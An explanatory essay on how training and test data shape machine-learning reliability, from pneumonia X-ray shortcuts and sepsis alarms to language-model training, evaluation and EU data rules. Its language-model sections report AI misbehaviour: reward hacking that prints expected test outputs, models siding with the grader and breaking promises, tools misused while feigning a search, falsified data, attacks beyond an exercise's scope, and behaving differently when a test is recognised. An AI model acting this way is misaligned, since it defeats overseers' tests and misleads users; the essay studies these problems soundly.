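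A study of pneumonia illustrates how high a score a shortcut can produce. As in the study of chest drains, the score is the AUC, the chance of ranking a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing). *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) tested a model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on further X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the two training systems, so ranking patients only by how common it was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861.

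DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The same advice applies to the carmaker. If it films all its wheelchair users on a test track and everyone else on public streets, the detector may learn to recognise the track's fresh paint instead of wheelchair users. The crew should also film wheelchair users on ordinary streets, and film the track both empty and with other pedestrians.

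### Why equal scores can hide different models

In the X-ray datasets, both the lungs and the lettering predicted the labels, so the data did not determine which one the training algorithm would use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

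Suppose every wheelchair user in the carmaker's images has someone pushing them. One detector learns to recognise the person in the chair, and another learns to detect wheelchair users from the person pushing. Both find 95% of the wheelchair users in the test images. If 60% of wheelchair users on real streets travel alone, the first detector may still find about 95% of them, but the second will find only 0.4 × 95%, or 38%. Testing on another million images from the same source would not reveal this difference, but testing on twenty images of people wheeling themselves across the road probably would.

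*DINOv3* reports results for a real pair of this kind, the image models AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP. Both score 87.9% on the original ImageNet test, and they score 79.5% and 79.3%, respectively, on the rebuilt one. But on a set of deliberately difficult photographs, AIMv2 scores 74.5% and EVA-CLIP 81.6%, while AIMv2 makes fewer errors on artificially corrupted pictures. The models also differ in size and earlier training, so ImageNet isn't the only influence on them. But much smaller differences can matter. DeGrave told Physics World that a single set of published directions can lead to "a whole range of models", because training involves randomness.

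So if the carmaker retrains its detector on the same images and gets the same test score, it can't assume that the new detector will behave like the old one on the road. It also has to repeat the tests aimed at particular shortcuts and conditions.

### A sepsis alarm in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that warns doctors which patients may develop it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model caught 33% of the cases and that only 12% of its warnings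 were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Some of the gap came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill. A model can score well at predicting the wrong thing, as with the hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so a warning based on the order may come too late to be useful.

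Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its use in four American health systems between 2023 and 2025, over 227,091 patient visits. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, and this time the figures largely held up:

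| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. All four systems had adjusted the new model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it would have done without that adjustment.

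A good AUC doesn't show which cut-off a hospital needs or what share of its warnings will be correct. Michigan needed a cut-off as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's cut-off of 37 would have caught fewer. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth and more of its patients without sepsis could set off false alarms.

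The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching at most 42% of all cases. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

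### Eye clinics and voice boxes

Google developed a system that checks photographs of the eye for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that the system's performance depended on social and environmental conditions in the clinics, where many photographs were unusable. A test that uses only clear photographs misses this problem. If a system is right about 95% of usable photographs but one in five photographs is unusable, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all photographs.

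The technology could still work well in Thailand when the programme around it allowed for such problems. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a national screening programme that enrolled 7,940 patients from December 2018 to March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying damage that threatened patients' sight. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, and patients could be referred because their image was ungradable. The good result therefore reflects the rules and the specialists as well as the system. The carmaker could similarly make the car slow down when glare blinds the camera, but it would need to test how often that happens and whether the car detects it.

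In February 2026, *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* reported on a model that sorts images of the voice box into low and high risk. Its AUC was 0.89 on 1,226 images from the original source, 0.85 on 929 images from Greece and 0.88 on 150 from Spain. The differences could be due to chance, and with so few Spanish images, the true AUC for Spain could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.93.

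Even here, the model's low-risk labels were correct less often on the Greek data (79%) than on the original data (91%). Much of the drop comes from the mix of patients, since the published figures imply that high-risk images made up about 37% of the original set and 58% of the Greek one. A doctor in Greece who relied on the original 91% would trust a low-risk label too much, although the model could tell high-risk from low-risk images almost as well as before.

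These studies don't give a typical size for the gap between performance in testing and in real use. The two good medical results and the second sepsis model suggest that a large drop in performance isn't inevitable. Waymo's crash record measures a complete service with its own maps, sensors and remote staff, so it doesn't show how well a pedestrian detector's test score carried over to the street.

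### What can developers check after release?

The carmaker can compare images from its customers' cars with its dataset, using the same measures it used to compare the dataset with a target distribution. If night scenes make up 30% of the dataset and 45% of the live images, the comparison will show it. But these measures don't reliably show whether accuracy will fall. The voice-box model kept most of its accuracy in two new countries, so a warning about unfamiliar hospitals would have been largely unnecessary. With ImageNet, Recht and colleagues compared the one property they knew predicted accuracy, and the new pictures measured slightly easier than the old ones (0.73 compared with 0.71), yet accuracy was nearly 12 points lower on the new pictures.

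A second method checks each image separately and flags those unlike anything in the training data. Its value depends on how rare such images are. In the earlier example, 250 in 100,000 encounters (0.25%) were of a kind missing from the dataset. Suppose a program flags 90% of these and only 1% of the familiar encounters. It will flag 225 unfamiliar encounters and about 1,000 familiar ones, so fewer than one flag in five will be correct. That would be acceptable for choosing images to send to annotators, but not for making the car brake. The program would also miss 25 of the unfamiliar encounters, and it would not help when a familiar cue misleads the detector, as patients' positions did in the X-rays.

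Both methods look only at inputs. The probability of meeting an image x whose right answer is y is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

Monitoring the inputs can reveal a change in P(x), but not a change in P(y given x). Suppose a new law requires drivers to yield to people waiting at the kerb as well as to those already on the crossing. The images look the same, but the right answer for thousands of them has changed from "continue" to "yield".

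To detect such a change, the carmaker needs right answers for some live cases. It could ask annotators to label 1,000 random images a month under the current rules. If the detector normally fails on 1% of images, it will fail on about ten of the 1,000. The engineers could investigate whenever they see 16 or more failures, which would cause a false alarm in about one month in twenty. If the failure rate doubled to 2%, they would notice within the month about 85% of the time. If the detector normally failed on only one in 10,000 images, they would need 100,000 labels a month to notice a doubling equally well.

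Engineers can learn more from a limited number of labels by labeling images on which the detector was unsure or two detectors disagreed. As in a label audit, they also need a random sample to catch mistakes the detector made with high confidence, and they have to weight the results.

The system's own warnings can affect the labels too. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. A warning could prompt those orders and so raise the chance that it would be counted as correct. A large effect is less likely because they found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using warnings from the old one. But they describe changes in doctors' behaviour as a recognised problem with "no standard solution".

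Their definition also left out any patient whose sepsis nobody treated, just as a test leaves out a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector missed.

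## What is correct data for a language model?

The carmaker at least knows that its detector will be used on streets. A company that releases a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, doesn't know whether the next user will want a sonnet, a tax calculation or advice about a rash. Users set the tasks, so nobody can write an operational design domain that lists them all, and the training data have no fixed set of conditions to cover.

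The training data also record what people wrote, whereas a photograph of a crossing records what was in front of the camera. Suppose a country passes the law from the earlier example, which requires drivers to yield to people waiting at the kerb, but 90 of 100 web pages about crossings still give the old rule. All 100 pages accurately record what their writers wrote, but those 90, which were true when written, are now false. Engineers can't fix this by deleting every false sentence, because that would also remove much of the text of novels and the myths that articles quote to refute.

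### Matching the text

Developers first train a model to predict a huge collection of text, the corpus. The result is called a base model. For each text x, the penalty is −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. If p(x) is how often x really occurs in text of this kind, the average penalty is

H(p) + KL

H(p) measures how varied the text is, and no model can change it. KL, which Stefani and colleagues used to measure mismatch in aircraft data, is zero when p̂ equals p. Neither term depends on whether x is true. If a sentence about crossings could end with either rule, the model gets the lowest penalty by giving the old rule a probability of 90%, just as the carmaker's model copied drivers who failed to yield. A date or the name of a reliable source earlier in the text can shift that probability towards the truth, but only if writers who mention such things tend to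 be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that base models would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Their argument links producing statements to judging them. Mix true statements from the corpus with an equal number of random false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. Then

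err ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often they really occur. Training on text tends to keep δ small, because otherwise rescaling those probabilities would reduce the penalty.

Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind (the singleton rate, sr) approximates how often a new question will be about somebody absent from the corpus. The model can only guess that person's birthday, and it does guess, because the text it imitates usually gives a date. Kalai and colleagues prove that after N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

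err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million. For 100,000 examples, the correction is larger than 20%, so the theorem says nothing.

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, although the paper's introduction loosely describes it as a share of birthday facts. If a celebrity accounts for 80 of 100 mentions and 20 other people have one each, the singleton rate is 20%, but 20 of the 21 birthdays appear only once.

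The theorem assumes that the model learns from those examples alone and that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them. It doesn't make false statements inevitable in a finished product because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a system could answer from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would predict text poorly, but that need not matter to its users.

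More fundamentally, *Innovation* (2026) objects that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper extends, has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A true sentence about a village that Wikipedia doesn't cover could therefore count as a hallucination, while an error copied from Wikipedia would not. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from false ones but assumes that the corpus contains only valid ones, so its bound describes the effect of gaps in the corpus. Real corpora also contain errors, which models repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

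Further training removes many of these errors, but the usual way of scoring answers encourages guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

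p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. Without such a penalty, an answer key can be entirely true and still reward the wrong behaviour.

### What raters prefer

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The labels are now people's preferences, which often differ. The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, each labeller would have sided with the majority about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73.

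Random disagreement among raters does limited harm, because it shrinks the differences between scores without changing which answer scores higher. A taste that raters share is more serious because it can change which answer scores higher. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that if one answer scores d points more than another, raters will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). Suppose 60% of raters prefer the more flattering of two equally accurate answers. Flattery is then worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the raters can seldom check the facts, perhaps only 55% prefer a right answer to a wrong one written in the same style, which makes accuracy worth about 0.20 points. If the two effects are additive, a flattering wrong answer will score higher than a plain right one. Hiring more raters with the same taste would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

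In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Developers now test for flattery, but it can be hard to reduce without changing a model's tone in other ways. In its system card (a published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported markedly less flattery than in the previous version, but slightly more replies that were too discouraging or moralising.

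Length can distort scores too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria of HealthBench, a test of medical advice. OpenAI therefore deducts points from answers over 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra came third of five OpenAI models before this adjustment and first after it. The adjustment is reasonable, but the ranking depends on a choice about how much length should change the score.

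### When the grader is wrong

When a program can check the answer, developers can do without raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A test program that accepts incomplete code, as some in SWE-Bench Pro did, labels that code wrongly. Because the model's own attempts determine which labels it receives, training can lead it towards answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

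Suppose honest attempts at difficult coding tasks pass 30% of the time, and one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that always passes, such as recognising the test's inputs and printing the expected outputs. The engineers keep the attempts that pass and train the next version to imitate them. Each round multiplies the ratio of tricks to honest attempts by 1/0.3. If the honest attempts don't improve, tricks will make up 58% of all attempts after six rounds, even though the grader was wrong about only one attempt in 1,000 at the start. If honest attempts start passing nearly every time, the trick loses its advantage, so the danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the model.

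A grader that rejects one right answer in ten at random would lower the pass rate for honest attempts from 30% to 27%, which slows learning without favouring any trick. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that when models that relate images to text supplied the rewards, rewarding failures reduced the final training score more than failing to reward successes did.

One set of results seemed to suggest that rewards needn't be right at all. As *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese model for mathematics, became substantially more accurate when they trained it with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) re-examined the finding with three kinds of faulty reward:

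- a random reward, which is 1 half the time whatever the answer
- an inverted reward, which is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones
- a reward for matching a wrong answer that was the most common among the model's own attempts

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. The training method compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem. Right and wrong attempts both average 0.5, so the expected difference is zero and the improvement must have another source. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also attributes the gains to memorised answers, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. Better reasoning could produce the same change, so these questions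 can't by themselves show that memory was responsible.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examined the effect of clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the model, using problems believed to be absent from Qwen2.5-Math's training data. Under clipping, random rewards mainly changed how varied the model's answers were. Less variety helps if the most likely answer is already right, but it can also make the model settle on a poor one. Shao and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that developers can tolerate faulty graders. It shows that scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with the reward.

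Training can also teach a model to aim at the grader's approval in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They took two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copies broke the promise this often:

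| Saved version of o3 | Grader wants completion, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Setting the two authorities against each other matters because, if the documents had described only the grader, the model might have inferred that OpenAI's leaders wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

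The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents that said the grader wanted honesty caused the large change. This is good evidence that the late version followed the grader, although the table covers only two stages of one run and one kind of task. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, but the amount varied between tests. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues measured versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

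A model of this kind behaves well whenever it has learned that the grader rewards good behaviour. Its test scores then can't distinguish it from a model that would behave well even without a grader.

### Test prompts and real conversations

Developers often write or select test prompts because they are difficult. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard prompts in the Astra card do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI researchers developed to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies. This is close to the random sampling that Neyman favoured,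 but it covers only part of the traffic, because the sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Among types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for hard prompts. Predicting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as their method, partly because many rates hardly changed.

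The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real systems, rather than the prompts, caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Representative prompts are therefore not enough if the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar limit at the bank Nubank, which tests customer-service agents with simulated tools. Those tests leave out delays and lasting changes in the bank's real systems.

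Random sampling also reveals little about very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. If the new model has abilities that users couldn't try before, old conversations may also contain nothing that triggers a failure.

Even a well-matched test is misleading if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted or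 whether its behaviour changes.

Let a be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, and suppose it never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at a rate u when it doesn't recognise a test, the measured rate is

m = (1 − a)u

In one test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Let a be the share of runs the model recognised as tests, and u the rate at which it falsifies data when it doesn't recognise a test. If it never falsifies data when it does recognise one, u would be 0.34% if it had recognised half the runs, which is still low, but 17% if it had recognised 99%. If it had recognised every run, the measured rate would be zero whatever u is.

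Nobody knows a, because a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of runs at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In October 2025, Anthropic similarly withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, saying it did not trust the tests to represent behaviour in the real situations they imitated (quoted in Willison, 2025).

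Using real prompts makes test recognition less common but doesn't eliminate it. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found that signs of test recognition were at most 2.6 times as common in simulated conversations as in real ones. OpenAI then simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was still flagged less often when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, but the models may have recognised other tests without mentioning them.

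Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

When a model recognises a simulation, its bad behaviour can also be harder to interpret. In simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated. The institute notes that if the model attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, these results are much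 weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

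## What must developers show, and how does a safety argument use data?

Before the carmaker can sell its pedestrian detector, it has to persuade someone outside the company that its data are good enough. Laws and standards list the properties it should demonstrate but leave it to choose nearly all the numbers. It then has to defend those numbers in an assurance case, and some of that defence always rests on judgement.

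### What the rules require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the text of the Act's data rules as of July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible".

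Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, identify gaps and examine the data for harmful biases. Having to state assumptions might have helped with the hospital program that used cost as its label. If its developers had had to write "medical cost measures health needs", a reviewer could have challenged that assumption.

Article 10 doesn't define how representative is "sufficiently" representative, or how many errors may remain when removing more is possible but expensive. The European Commission's short summary above the legal text omits both "sufficiently" and the allowance for remaining errors, and calls for data that are "representative, and free of errors". The summary has no legal force, and hardly any large dataset could meet its standard. Even MNIST, the cleanest of the ten test sets that Northcutt and colleagues audited, had 15 confirmed errors.

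These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. A company that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

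Article 10 doesn't bind the carmaker directly, even after those dates. The Act puts cars, trains and aircraft on a separate list of products, and the 2026 amendment added machinery. For these products, EU lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write the detailed rules for each industry. Article 10 will therefore apply directly to a detector in a medical scanner, but a detector in a car will be subject to whichever of its requirements lawmakers include in the vehicle rules.

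The 2026 amendment also widened who may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know patients' race to show that the hospital program disadvantaged Black patients, and EU privacy law protects such data. A new Article 4a lets developers process it if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. They must delete the data afterwards. The exception previously covered only developers of high-risk systems, but it now also covers other developers and organisations that use AI systems.

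A European standard is supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the Commission has accepted a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers. The German standards body DIN still lists the data standard, prEN 18284, as a project on its page *Artificial Intelligence*. Work began in September 2024, and the planned scope includes ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

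In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), the head of the working group described a draft with chapters on raw data, annotations, and the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets. The draft also covered the "semantic independence" of test data. The group was not standardising the exception for sensitive data, partly because none of its members knew how to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

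The timing of such standards can be uncertain. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a related draft, on quality management, failed to win the required approval in a consultation that closed in January 2026, but Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, now lists it as published. For data, developers can already consult a 2024 European technical report, which adapts its quality measures from international standards, according to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*.

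Aviation has more specific guidance. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sets out numbered objectives for companies that seek approval:

- DA-04 asks them to write requirements for data quality, covering matters such as the origin of the data, the labelling process, completeness, representativeness, and the independence of training and test sets.
- DM-07 asks them to verify the data against those requirements throughout the process.
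- DM-08 asks them to confirm that both the datasets and the operational design domain (ODD) are appropriate.

DM-08 is the most demanding, because a dataset can match a faulty ODD perfectly. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a formal but non-binding proposal that builds on this guidance and the AI Act's requirements.

Under the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), developers are expected to derive dataset requirements from safety requirements and analyse how faults in a dataset could cause harm. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in general. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025) records a public consultation on adopting the series' first part, an overview, as a European standard.

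In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published principles calling for data that represent the intended patients and for test sets independent of training sets. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA also asks manufacturers how they collected and labelled their data, and how well their devices work for relevant groups of patients.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | General numerical threshold |
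|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as complete and free of errors as possible | None |
| prEN 18284 | Draft European standard | Measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness | None in the published scope |
| EASA's objectives | Guidance, with a formal proposal in consultation from November 2025 | Written data requirements, verification against them, and a check of the ODD | None; the applicant proposes values |
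| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Dataset requirements that follow from safety requirements | None |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary standards | Quality measures and a process for managing them | None; the organisation sets targets |
| FDA | Principles and draft guidance | Data that represent the intended patients, and independent test data | None |

None of these rules sets a general number, which is reasonable. If a law allowed 1% of labels to be wrong, the carmaker could mislabel every wheelchair user and still comply. The same limit could force a developer to spend money correcting labels that don't affect safety. But without a number in the rules, an assessor has to judge the developer's reasons for choosing its own.

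### Building the argument

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer a method for setting out those reasons. They developed it at the University of York, and it runs from the safety requirements for a component to its use in a complete system. The carmaker would go through the data stage roughly as follows:

1. **Data requirements.** The engineers translate safety requirements into requirements for relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data. If the detector has to work at any hour, they might require images in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights and under street lamps.
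2. **Justification.** They explain why data that meet these requirements would make it possible to train a model that is safe enough. This usually takes expert review and statistical analysis.
3. **Three datasets.** Developers train the detector on development data and compare versions on internal test data. A team with a different mindset gathers verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the detector fail.
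4. **A log of choices.** The engineers record decisions such as using images from an experimental car, and explain why they expect the images to be valid for the production car.
5. **Validation results.** They check all three datasets against the requirements and explain every shortfall.

The developers must not see the verification data. If they learned that the detector had missed a particular man in fog, they could train a version that finds him but still misses other people in fog.

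Specific requirements can expose flaws in training data that vague ones miss. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. A written requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed this. They also cite a study of eye images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after its developers stopped settling labels by a majority vote of three specialists and had the same specialists resolve their disagreements instead. A requirement for "expert labels" would have allowed either method.

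A dataset can pass validation with known gaps, so an assessor has to read the explanations for those gaps as well as the result. In one AMLAS example, 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. The engineers identify the missing combinations and explain why the gaps are acceptable. This is realistic, because some data would be too dangerous to collect, such as data that requires putting a child in front of a fast car.

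All this work supports the claim that the data are sufficient. That claim depends on two others: that the data requirements are sufficient (A), and that the datasets meet them (B). Since both have to be true,

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of B, after many measurements, but only 80% sure of A. Then they can't be more than 80% sure that the data are sufficient, however many more images they check.

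Under AMLAS, data are sufficient if they make a safe model possible, because Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone can't guarantee one. Separate stages of the argument cover training and testing. This approach avoids much of the circularity in Bokulich and Parker's definition of adequacy.

### Eight figures on a country road

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, their emergency-braking demonstrator. Its ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, and the car drives no faster than 70 kilometres an hour. The team wrote 20 data requirements, many of them adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues:

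- **Relevance (seven):** Every image shows a road from a vehicle, in the camera's format, from its position and in conditions within the ODD. An image with people contains exactly one person. People and other objects are of types that can appear in the ODD.
- **Completeness (seven):** The data include the full range of environmental conditions, all types of pedestrian, every pace from standing still to 15 kilometres an hour, all viewing angles, distances from 10 to 100 metres, partial views of people, and the effects of known system failures.
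- **Balance (three):** The data are fair with respect to sex and age, and include images with and without pedestrians.
- **Accuracy (three):** Every pedestrian has a correct label and a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension.

The simulator's catalogue offered eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The team put each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, which made 4,928 in all. It then argued that the data met the requirements, partly from measurements and partly from judgement:

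| Claim about the data | Evidence | Measurement or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| People appear at 10 to 100 metres | A chart of the distances | Measurement |
| The boxes and labels are accurate | The simulator's own record of each figure's pixels, and a manual check of a sample | Measurement, but only of the simulated world |
| All types of pedestrian appear | The eight figures in the catalogue | Judgement that the catalogue defines who can appear |
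| The balance of age and sex is fair | Shares of each group beside Swedish population and accident figures | Measured shares, but a chosen target |
| People move at the full range of paces | The varied shapes of the boxes, as a sign of moving arms and legs | An inference from an indirect measurement |
| Partial views appear | Figures cut off by the edge of the image | Measured, with a judgement that these views are enough |
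| The effects of system failures appear | No such images in the data log | Neither |
| The 20 requirements are sufficient | A formal review by the project's partners | Judgement |

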